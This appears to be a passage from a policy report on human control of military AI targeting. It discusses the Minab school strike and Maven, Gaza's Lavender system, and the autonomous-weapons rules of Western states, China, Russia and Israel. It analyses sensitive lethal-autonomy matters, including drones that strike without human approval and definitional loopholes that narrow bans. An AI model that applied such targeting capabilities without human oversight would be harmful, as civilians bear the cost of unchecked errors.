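The system clearly misidentified friendly aircraft, and people who might have stopped it were present. How to divide the blame is more debatable. If a unit teaches its crew to trust the display, a crew member who does so is following instructions, and better individual judgment would help only if the unit's procedures left room for it. Kahn and colleagues similarly place the fault with senior officers rather than the operator's psychology when procedures call for more reliance on software than its accuracy warrants.

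Fifteen years earlier, an American crew had made the opposite mistake. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

### Target-generating software in Gaza

Israel's military has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues treat this as established, but how carefully people checked the results is disputed.

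According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender produced a name. The record of the September hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, includes the best-known article on the system, by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the results to the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. They discuss this only in a footnote, and outsiders would need the military's logs to settle it.

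If their correction is right, the reviewers had more control than critics claimed, though the civilians were not necessarily safer. Human control makes people responsible for an attack, but it restrains the attack only if those people want restraint. A commander who accepts a 70% match instead of a 90% match has decided, before any review begins, that more wrong names will reach the list. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said at the hearing that if commanders have accepted a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within limits that people chose. Mysyshyn added that AI would not correct a system built on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target.

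### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Reports of the death toll range from just over 150 to at least 175. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault.

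The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been inside the military compound. Anyone looking at newer satellite pictures could have seen the change, and the school had a website. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017.

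An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* explains that this observation went into a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, likewise names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures.

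The role of AI is less certain. American forces were using Maven, which began as the drone-footage project that Google left in 2018. By 2026 Maven combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike a target and how. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a speech in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described these functions. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Claude worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish that the school was one of them.

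In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources who said people were responsible. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that Pentagon investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI among the causes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Palantir's Maven software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence against its software.

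The two accounts are compatible, because software can work as its makers intended while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. According to Bloomberg, AI contributed because people trusted it too much, and The New Indian Express stresses that available reporting does not show an AI system deciding to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when. The reported finding still comes from officials speaking anonymously. In October, according to The Straits Times, Pentagon officials planned to hold back the investigators' report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months.

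The pace of the strikes probably mattered too. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. However, planners had presumably prepared many of them beforehand, and several people could work at once. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. The New York Times (2026) reported early in the inquiry that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war.

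The Minab strike fits Ekelhof's account better than a theory based only on the final approval. The last officer to approve the strike could have followed every step correctly and still relied on a label that nobody had updated since 2019. Investigators examined the work of Central Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agency that supplies satellite imagery. Each may have seen only its own part of the process, which makes responsibility hard to trace.

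A state remains legally responsible even when the blame is spread among many people. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

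### Mistakes people make without such software

Defenders of decision-support software reply that armies made terrible mistakes long before they had it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites an American strike in October 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan, and another in August 2021 that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed someone innocent. A complete software log would not depend on their willingness to report it.

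Software might have caught the error in Minab, and some targeting experts hope it can catch such errors. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can detect changes in imagery, and a program that compared pictures of the compound from 2013 and 2017 could have flagged the new wall and the playground. A source told Bloomberg that after the strike Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind proposed targets and flag inconsistencies.

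But the reply does not show that adding AI makes the whole process safer. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, and the software has probably improved since.

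Deaths could also rise even as accuracy improves, because software lets an army attack more often. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps with Maven and 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. A team without software might choose 10 targets an hour and get one wrong. The reviewer in the one-minute example approves 57 an hour, of which three are wrong. That reviewer makes three times as many mistakes an hour, even though each strike is about half as likely to be a mistake. Semafor raised the same worry about automation making deadly errors at scale.

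A defender could answer that more strikes may end a war sooner and save lives overall. That is possible, but testing it would require figures on how many strikes, out of thousands, hit their intended targets. At the hearing, Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon was collecting such figures.

### Slower approval, better training or better records

The witnesses in September mostly agreed about the problem but emphasised different remedies. Mysyshyn's evidence suggested slowing approval down. She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation in time, and said that in Ukraine AI had cut the time taken to make decisions from hours to minutes. She wanted tests under realistic time pressure to show whether operators can interrupt a system.

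A delay matters little when the target is a building, because it cannot move. At the naval installation in Minab, a few more hours might have allowed someone to order a new photograph or search for the school's website. There is far less time when the target is a rocket launcher or a missile, so a sensible rule would set a minimum review time for each type of target. It would also have to say what the reviewer must check, since spending longer on the same database entry would not help.

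Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for more AI education across the armed forces and special training for those who work with targeting and intelligence. He warned that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can substantially change its outputs, which users of ordinary software would not expect. The West Point results offer some support for training. But even a well-trained officer in February 2026 would have needed the analyst's 2019 note, and training cannot protect a reviewer whose commander punishes refusals.

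Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's existing annual reports to Congress on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. Feldstein wanted reviews after operations to establish whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. The Senate committee's proposed requirement to keep target records would help here if it also covered software that only advises.

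Chapa cautioned that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation. They could still recover what it displayed, how long the reviewer looked and what the reviewer did next, which is most of what they need to judge the reviewer's conduct. Lack of staff may be a bigger obstacle. The Pentagon's inspector general found in May that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost personnel and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

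Records restrain a government only if someone outside the chain of command can read them. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said information about military AI had often come from journalists and whistleblowers. The House committee's defence bill would give the committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate draft has similar language.

Records are the most useful of the three remedies to start with because they would show whether the other two work. If a unit logs a thousand approvals at 20 seconds each and no refusals, its reviewers are probably not checking much. The Pentagon could publish such totals without naming any targets. In exercises, it could also add known false targets to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, which would replace the invented 50% in the example with a measured figure.

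## What other Western democracies require

Britain, France, Germany and Australia, like the United States, have no statute that sets how closely people must supervise an autonomous weapon. Their governments rely on policies, and the British, French and Australian policies do not require a person to approve each attack. Unlike the United States, all four countries have joined Additional Protocol I, and its Article 36 legally obliges them to carry out weapons reviews. The European Union lets its members choose their own weapons, but a binding rule limits which ones its defence research money may pay for.

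### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets Britain's standard, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean watching the weapon in real time or setting limits on it before launch. The loitering munition that searches a 10 km square for armoured vehicles could therefore meet the standard with no human in the loop, if a commander had fixed its area, flying time and type of target, and the ministry thought these limits were enough for the circumstances. British officials have much the same freedom to interpret "context-appropriate" as the Pentagon has to interpret "appropriate".

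The UK Ministry of Defence also told Parliament that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In a 2024 statement to the United Nations, the UK Government defined such weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility. The promise not to build them therefore adds almost nothing to the government's policy. If ministers decide that a time limit and a search area are enough human involvement, a munition with both limits is not fully autonomous, regardless of what it does after launch.

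An older British definition made the promise even easier to keep by describing an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction". In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Professor Christian Enemark told a House of Lords inquiry that this definition seemed to cover only some highly sophisticated future AI, while the broader definitions used elsewhere covered weapons that already exist.

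The inquiry's December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* cited the 2022 policy as the government's overall approach. Ministers declined to adopt a definition but committed to keeping nuclear weapons under human political control. A definition would have let Parliament test the claim that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons, though it might have become outdated quickly.

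The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* later set out detailed rules. Officials and the armed forces must follow it because it is a Joint Service Publication (JSP). It defines dependability as how far users can rely on a system to work safely, securely and correctly in a given context, including the mission, the surroundings and the role of people. It also requires each major part of the defence organisation to have a senior officer who is accountable for the responsible use of AI. The manual is more practical than the 2022 policy, but the ministry can rewrite it without asking Parliament.

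Campaigners saw some value in the 2022 text. Their first reaction, Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, called it significant that the government accepted a line that machines should not cross, but complained about the lack of detail. (Article 36 is a campaign group named after the treaty provision.)

British members of Parliament vote on defence spending in large totals and do not approve individual contracts. They have a little more influence over the use of force. In 2013 the House of Commons voted against air strikes on Syria, and the prime minister, David Cameron, called them off. But this influence rests on custom, and in 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria without a vote.

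### France's fully and partly autonomous weapons

In January 2020, Florence Parly, then France's armed forces minister, set up a standing Defence Ethics Committee to advise her and her successors. Its members include civilians and officers. In an April 2021 opinion, the committee rejected *fully autonomous* lethal weapons but accepted *partly autonomous* ones.

It defined a "fully autonomous" weapon as one that could change its own rules for engaging targets and act without any human commander having assessed the situation. A commander using a partly autonomous weapon first assesses the situation, then assigns the weapon tasks limited in time and space, which may include identifying and engaging targets.

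French policy differs less from American policy than these labels suggest. Once launched into its 10 km square, the munition with no human in the loop is plainly autonomous under Directive 3000.09, but it seems to be only partly autonomous under the French scheme, because a commander judged the situation and set the limits. France has mainly ruled out software that rewrites its own orders, which few commanders would want. That still excludes a munition that finds no tanks in its square and starts searching the next one on its own, or one that learns new targets in flight.

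The committee's approach has the advantage of requiring an identifiable officer to judge each situation before handing over any task. But it does not require anyone to check the situation again during the flight.

Ministers have followed the opinion's main distinction, but no law requires them to. The French parliament votes on the yearly budget and on multi-year programming laws that set overall plans for the armed forces, but not on individual contracts. Under Article 35 of the constitution, the government must inform parliament of a military intervention abroad within three days of its start. It needs parliament's approval only to continue beyond four months, so a short war could end before any approval was required.

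### How the German parliament bought loitering munitions

German governments have long said they reject lethal weapons beyond human control, and the 2021 coalition agreement repeated this. Such an agreement is a political promise between parties, so nobody can enforce it in court. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has much more power over weapons purchases than over how closely humans must supervise the weapons.

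In Germany, defence contracts worth more than €25 million go to the Bundestag's budget committee before the ministry can sign them. The agenda for a 2026 meeting, *Tagesordnung 44. Sitzung*, names five members to report on one computer contract, each from a different parliamentary group, including the opposition Greens, Left and AfD. The contract papers are restricted, so these members can read details the public cannot.

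A purchase of loitering munitions went through this procedure. In April 2025 the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, bought these attack drones from two German companies for testing, with results due by the end of the year. According to Calibre Defence, they were the HX-2 from Helsing and the Virtus from Stark Defence. Helsing says the HX-2 can find and attack targets without a continuous data link and that an operator stays "in or on the loop", so the company does not promise that someone will approve each attack.

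The defence ministry then proposed contracts worth €4.3 billion in total, according to Pflueger (2026), who writes for the antimilitarist research group IMI. On February 25, 2026, the committee approved much less:

- **First orders.** Each company received about €269 million, DroneXL (2026) reports, under framework agreements that run for seven years.
- **Ceiling.** The committee capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new parliamentary vote for anything more, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026).
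- **Reports.** The ministry has to report to parliament on future spending under the agreements.

The ministry can therefore spend €2 billion, less than half of what it had proposed, before it has to return for further approval. Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* describes the arrangement as "control-by-instalment". It also reports that the Greens were worried about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. The army plans to give the first drones to its armoured brigade in Lithuania. Tens of thousands could follow, according to the German news agency dpa in *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026).

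No comparable committee in London or Paris could have halved the sum. But the reported conditions are about money and do not require anyone to see a target before a drone strikes it. Pflueger, who opposes the purchase, complains that Germany was buying its first dedicated attack drones with hardly any political debate, while the public argued about whether they worked. The conditions support his complaint. The committee could, for example, use the same power to refuse the next instalment until the ministry reports how often the drones mistake civilian lorries for military ones.

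Its control also depends on what members learn before they decide. The ministry prepared a third contract, with Rheinmetall, initially worth about €300 million. Members had not yet been told the price or the number of drones, according to a *Der Spiegel* report cited by the left-wing newspaper *junge Welt*. *Der Spiegel* still expected them to approve the contract.

The Bundestag also decides whether German forces may take part in armed operations abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs parliament's consent for these operations, and a 2005 statute sets out the procedure. Members can accept or reject a mission but cannot change its terms, and in an emergency they may vote after it has begun. They can also end a mission by withdrawing their consent. However, stationing a brigade in an allied country in peacetime is not an armed operation, so drones like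 the HX-2 can be in Lithuania, with trained crews, long before parliament has to decide about using them.

### Australia's layers of control

At the Geneva talks in 2019, Australia described its approach as a "system of control". It counts every stage at which people shape what a weapon does as human control, not only the moment of attack. These stages include design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and the choice of targets. The approach does not require a person to approve each strike. It resembles Merel Ekelhof's account of targeting and shares the weakness that responsibility becomes hard to trace.

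Practice can be stricter than policy. In December 2025 an uncrewed Australian jet, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, shot down a target drone in a test after a crew in another aircraft had authorised the shot. The policy would not have prevented a test without that authorisation.

Australia's parliament has the least power of the four over military operations. The government can send forces to war without a vote in either chamber, and in 2023 a parliamentary inquiry recommended that the executive keep that power. Parliament approves defence spending but not individual weapons contracts.

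### The European Union's exemption and its funding ban

The EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, does not restrict autonomous weapons because it exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company supplies them. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so if a company also sold a weapon's image-recognition software to a police force, that civilian version would have to comply with the Act.

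The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) created the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development. Article 10(6) bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions". The ban applies to strikes against humans. In *The European Defence Fund*, a report for the campaign group Article 36, Turek (2024) calls the regulation the first binding international act to address autonomy in weapons explicitly.

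The clause requires only the possibility of human control, so a munition that can be switched between human approval and automatic attack might qualify even if an army always used the automatic setting. The regulation does not define meaningful human control or specify whether an attack on a tank counts as a strike against the people inside. If it does not count, a munition that targets armoured vehicles could receive funding even with no human involved in the decision to attack.

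An express exception also keeps funding available for early-warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". This would help a company that develops an automatic gun against drone swarms. The exception could be harder to apply to a drone that protects a convoy by attacking the soldiers who threaten it. Critics of the American exemptions are troubled by the same kind of case.

Companies start the review by submitting an ethics self-assessment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then screens it with independent experts and must reject proposals it considers ethically unacceptable. ENAAT (2025), a network of groups that oppose the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise". It also finds it suspicious that the Commission excluded no companies from the 2021 round. Those exclusions fall under general rules on which companies can receive EU money, so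 their absence is weak evidence about whether a forbidden weapon passed the screening. ENAAT's objection that the screening is secret is stronger, because outsiders can hardly check a decision without seeing the reasoning.

The clause also applies to only a small part of European defence spending. The Fund has about €9.5 billion for the seven years to 2027, and the German ministry wanted to commit nearly half that amount to two types of loitering munition. The Fund does not pay for producing or using weapons. A government could use national money to develop and buy a munition that the Fund had refused to support.

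### Which limits a minister could change

| | Supervision required | Legal force | Who reviews | What parliament can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | "Context-appropriate human involvement"; limits set before launch may be enough | Policy that ministers can change | The defence ministry | Overall budgets; combat operations by custom only |
| **France** | No fully autonomous weapons; commanders must set limits for partly autonomous ones | Policy based on non-binding advice | The defence ministry, with advice from the ethics committee | Overall budgets and plans; interventions that continue beyond four months |
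| **Germany** | No lethal weapons beyond human control | Political commitment | The defence ministry | Contracts above €25 million; armed operations abroad |
| **Australia** | Human control spread over all stages, without approval of each strike | Policy that ministers can change | The defence department | Overall budgets; no vote on going to war |
| **European Union** | The possibility of meaningful human control over strikes against humans, in projects that the Defence Fund supports | Binding regulation until the end of 2027 | The Commission and independent experts | Changes to the regulation, which need the European Parliament and member governments |

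The weapons reviews are compulsory, as are the parliamentary votes under the French constitution and the German statute. But the reviews apply existing law, which does not require a human in the loop, and the voting rules determine who may send forces abroad. The Defence Fund clause is the only binding rule in these countries that sets a level of human control over autonomous weapons, and it applies only to grants.

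The standards that would matter most to the crew operating a loitering munition are therefore the easiest to change. A British defence secretary could replace the 2022 policy and a French minister could ignore the ethics committee without a vote, though either might face criticism. Germany's parliamentary committee can hinder a change by withholding money, but only with a majority, which the governing parties normally have.

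This is roughly the American position before Congress took up its own proposals, with two clear differences. Germany's legislators see and approve contracts that Congress would mostly handle as lines in a budget. The American directive publicly specifies which officials must approve an autonomous weapon and what they must check, in more detail than the British and French policy statements.

### What rearmament has changed since 2022

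After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's weapons purchases changed faster than its principles. In December 2020, the Social Democrats had stopped their own coalition from arming drones that a pilot would have flown and fired remotely. The budget committee approved missiles for those drones in April 2022, six weeks after the invasion. Less than four years later, it approved munitions that can home in on a target without an operator guiding them.

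Britain has gone furthest in preparing to revise its rules as well. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on June 30, provides more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years, about 1.7% of planned defence spending. Several of the projects bear directly on who chooses targets:

- Project NYX (£220 million) will build armed autonomous drones to fly beside Apache helicopters.
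- Project ASGARD (£370 million) links sensors, software and weapons to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.
- A new AI taskforce will work on swarms of uncrewed systems, among other things.

In the British plan, as in the US Army's plans, "autonomous" may refer only to how the machines move. But the British plan also promises new policy frameworks for dependable and responsible AI, which it describes as critical to keeping public trust. A new Uncrewed Systems Centre will take the lead on regulating autonomy. It is also meant to help the forces use more uncrewed systems, so it may find it hard to recommend rules that slow their adoption.

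British ministers have hinted at where policy on autonomous weapons is heading. When a Labour MP asked in June 2025 whether the regulations were adequate, the minister Luke Pollard began his answer with the government's plan for networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems (Hansard, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). His successor, Al Carns, later suggested that exceptional circumstances might require removing people from targeting decisions, according to Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*. The article also reports that the defence ministry had begun a review in February because of concern that the rules were out of date.

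MiGFlug's aviation blog post *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) goes further. It reports that some weapons foreseen in the investment plan would strike without a person authorising each attack, and treats this as a break with the past. Neither outlet is a strong source. The 2022 policy already accepted limits set before launch, so the break would be smaller than the blog suggests, though a minister openly planning to rely on that option would be new.

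Parliament will get a yearly report on the investment plan, the first by July 2027. The report will cover progress and changes in spending, but there is no stated duty to report on human involvement. The plan came from the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, according to the government's publication page, so its successors will decide what the promised frameworks contain.

France and Australia have also committed more money to defence without visibly changing their limits on autonomous weapons. In July 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced an extra €6.5 billion for defence over two years, on top of a military programming law worth €413 billion. Two months later, Australia ordered a fleet of Ghost Shark uncrewed submarines for A$1.7 billion. Governments whose policies already permit autonomous attacks within set limits do not need to rewrite those policies when they acquire the weapons.

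The EU offers the best evidence that a written limit can survive rearmament. In December 2025 it amended the Defence Fund regulation, among other things to let Ukrainian companies take part, and left the ban in Article 10(6) unchanged. The law firm CMS notes that the European Parliament and Austria are among those who still want strict limits on autonomous weapons. But the Fund ends on December 31, 2027, and the ban ends with it unless a successor includes one. Governments that no longer want the ban can leave it out of the successor without having to vote to repeal it.

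### What people in nine countries accept

One might expect elected governments to follow their voters on autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence of what those voters think. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for the paper between January 28 and March 2, 2026, 1,000 each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland, the United States, Taiwan and China. The survey did not include Australia.

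Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the software had progressively more independence.

| Average rating | Britain | France | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-lethal* | | | | |
| Finding supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.39 | 5.33 | 5.22 |
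| Recommending evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.08 | 5.10 | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt communications | 4.71 | 5.06 | 4.91 | 4.99 |
| *Lethal* | | | | |
| Identifying targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 5.03 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.93 | 4.80 | 4.83 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.42 | 4.15 | 4.31 |

In all nine countries, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous lethal system lowest of all. Among lethal uses, the step from suggesting attacks to carrying them out cost between 0.5 and 0.7 points in the four countries shown. The matching step among non-lethal uses cost at most 0.23. Even so, only the British average for the last item falls below 4, the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which is a slip for a scale that starts at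 1.)

These ratings seem inconsistent with the strong agreement in Britain, France and Germany that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, which averaged above 6 out of 7. The wording of the autonomous item may partly explain the difference, because it describes a *defence* system that destroys *enemy* units and doesn't mention civilians. A drone that hunts people in a town would probably have scored lower. About a third of the French sample and a quarter of the German and British samples also had no opinion and did not rate the autonomous system.

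Support for military uses of AI was much higher among people who thought AI was good for society and, to a lesser degree, among those readier to accept the use of force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no link to support for the six uses taken together. It was linked to lower support for the fully autonomous system, but only about a quarter as strongly as seeing AI as beneficial was linked to higher support.

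European policy broadly matches these opinions. Governments use AI to analyse images and suggest targets, which most people accept, and promise to keep humans involved in killing, which nearly everyone wants. This match does not show that public opinion shaped the policies. The British policy dates from 2022 and the French from 2021, well before the survey, and Jungherr and colleagues did not study how officials respond to opinion.

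The differences between countries suggest that public opinion and government policy are not closely connected. British respondents gave military AI the lowest ratings of the nine samples, yet their government has been the most open about revising its rules. German respondents agreed most strongly of the three publics that machines should not decide about life and death, but the reported conditions on the drone contracts dealt with spending. Voters seem to give governments considerable freedom, perhaps because few voters know what the term "context-appropriate" permits.

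The war may also be moving voters and governments in the same direction. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more favourable to military AI. If public support rises as these countries buy more autonomous weapons, fear of Russia could explain both, even if public opinion had no influence on ministers.

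## How China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine compare

If elections, courts and a free press make governments supervise their weapons more closely, China and Russia are likely to accept less human supervision than Israel and Ukraine. War complicates the comparison, because Russia, Israel and Ukraine have all fought large wars since 2022, while China has not fought one since 1979. A government's declared policy can also be much stricter than the law that binds it or the conduct of its troops.

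### China's five conditions for an "unacceptable" weapon

In 2018, Chinese diplomats called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing or producing them. China defines these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover much less than it seems to, even though its diplomats can sound stricter than American ones. *China's position on autonomous weapons* traces the definition to five features that China listed the same year. China repeated the list in a 2022 working paper and called weapons with these features "unacceptable".

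The loitering munition with no human in the loop would not qualify.

| Feature | Meaning | The munition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive to kill | Has it |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Has it after launch, unless the commander's choice of area counts as control |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Has it when the enemy jams the link, though a timer still ends the flight |
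| Indiscriminate effects | It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets | Lacks it, because it looks for armoured vehicles |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected | Lacks it, because its software stays the same in flight |

*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a legal analysis published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, interprets the ban as covering only weapons that have all five features. Few weapons would, since indiscriminate ones are already illegal and few generals would want one that develops beyond its instructions. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by adding an off switch. China left the list open-ended, so negotiators could add a sixth condition and narrow the ban further.

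For all other autonomous weapons, China asks for "appropriate" human involvement, which is as vague as the American standard. But it also wants people to be able to suspend these weapons at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than Directive 3000.09, because nobody can suspend a munition whose radio link has failed. The jammed munition therefore fits neither of China's categories, "unacceptable" or "acceptable", and a Chinese diplomat could cite one part of the policy to defend it and another to condemn a rival's version.

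Chinese law adds little restraint. China joined Additional Protocol I in 1983, so it must conduct weapons reviews, but it does not publish them. The National People's Congress has never rejected a defence budget. In a paper for the CCW's members, China (2025) called the convention's role "irreplaceable". China can also block any rule proposed under the convention.

Evidence about Chinese practice comes mostly from arms fairs, parades and foreign officials. China bought the radar-hunting Harpy drone from Israel in the 1990s. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese companies were advertising drones as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. These advertisements do not show that the drones work as described or that the Chinese army would use them without an operator.

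### The Communist Party's reason to keep control

The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Political commissars share authority with military commanders in its larger units. A weapon that acts without orders is unwelcome in this system, whether or not it harms civilians, because it weakens the Party's control over armed force.

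This motive could produce real supervision, but mainly of decisions that matter politically. The Party has strong reason to insist that Xi decides whether to attack Taiwan, but much less reason to care whether a lieutenant or a computer chooses a particular lorry as a target once the attack has begun.

Distrust of officers can also make automation more attractive. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation or understand their superiors' intentions, and Xi has removed many senior officers since 2023, including two former defence ministers. Software does exactly what its programmers tell it, at least in principle, and it has no political ambitions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants AI to make decisions faster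 than its adversaries. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Party could have both control and speed by keeping the decision to fight at the top and automating much of what follows.

### Russia's loose idea of human control

Russia also endorses human control in principle. In 2022 its defence ministry adopted a concept for AI weapons under which people stay in control and remain responsible. Russian papers in Geneva list continuous supervision by an operator as only one way to exercise that control. Others are limits on targets, time and area, thorough testing, or a means of shutting the weapon down. A commander who programs a loitering munition before launch would satisfy this concept, and might also satisfy the American standard.

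Russia's definition excludes still more. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a survey by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, includes a paper that Russia submitted on the subject in 2022. Russia has defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance". A drone that destroys itself by diving into its target is arguably ordnance, so a treaty with this wording might not cover the weapons that Russia uses most. Russia opposes a new treaty in any case and did most of the obstructing in Geneva.

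Like China, Russia belongs to Additional Protocol I. Its domestic institutions have not restrained the government. The upper house of parliament voted 153 to 0 on February 22, 2022, to let the president use troops abroad, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A law passed that March set a penalty of up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the armed forces, which makes it dangerous for Russian journalists to investigate faulty drones.

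The strongest evidence that Russia has attacked with autonomous weapons concerns the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says needs no operator. Ukrainian specialists who examined wreckage reported that it contained a small Nvidia computer able to run image-recognition software. This also shows how little the US government could do, since its export controls should have kept the computer out of Russian weapons.

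No independent party has confirmed Ukraine's account of Russia's V2U drone. Wreckage seldom shows whether the crew had turned on the automatic mode, and Ukraine has an interest in describing Russian weapons as lawless and advanced because it needs foreign help against them. The account also conflicts with the CSIS view that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can carry out a whole attack alone, though the disagreement may be partly about whether a drone plans its own route when people choose the small area it searches.

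Evidence about ordinary Russian drones is much firmer. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity by attacking civilians with short-range drones in and around Kherson. Every attack had a human in the loop. The pilots watched their victims through cameras and deliberately steered the drones towards them or dropped explosives on them.

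### Israel's lawyers, judges and legislators

Israel's stated policy is close to the American one. Its diplomats argue that existing law is sufficient and that people exercise judgment throughout a weapon's design, testing and use, as well as at the moment of attack. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it has no treaty duty to review weapons, unlike Ukraine and the two authoritarian states, China and Russia. Israel says it conducts these reviews anyway.

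Israeli judges have gone further than American ones in examining how the army kills. In a 2006 case about targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the army must have well-founded information about a target's identity, arrest the person instead where feasible, and keep harm to bystanders proportionate. It also required an independent investigation afterwards. The army would find these conditions hard to meet if it let a drone's software choose whom to kill, because a confidence score is weak evidence of identity and a loitering munition cannot make an arrest.

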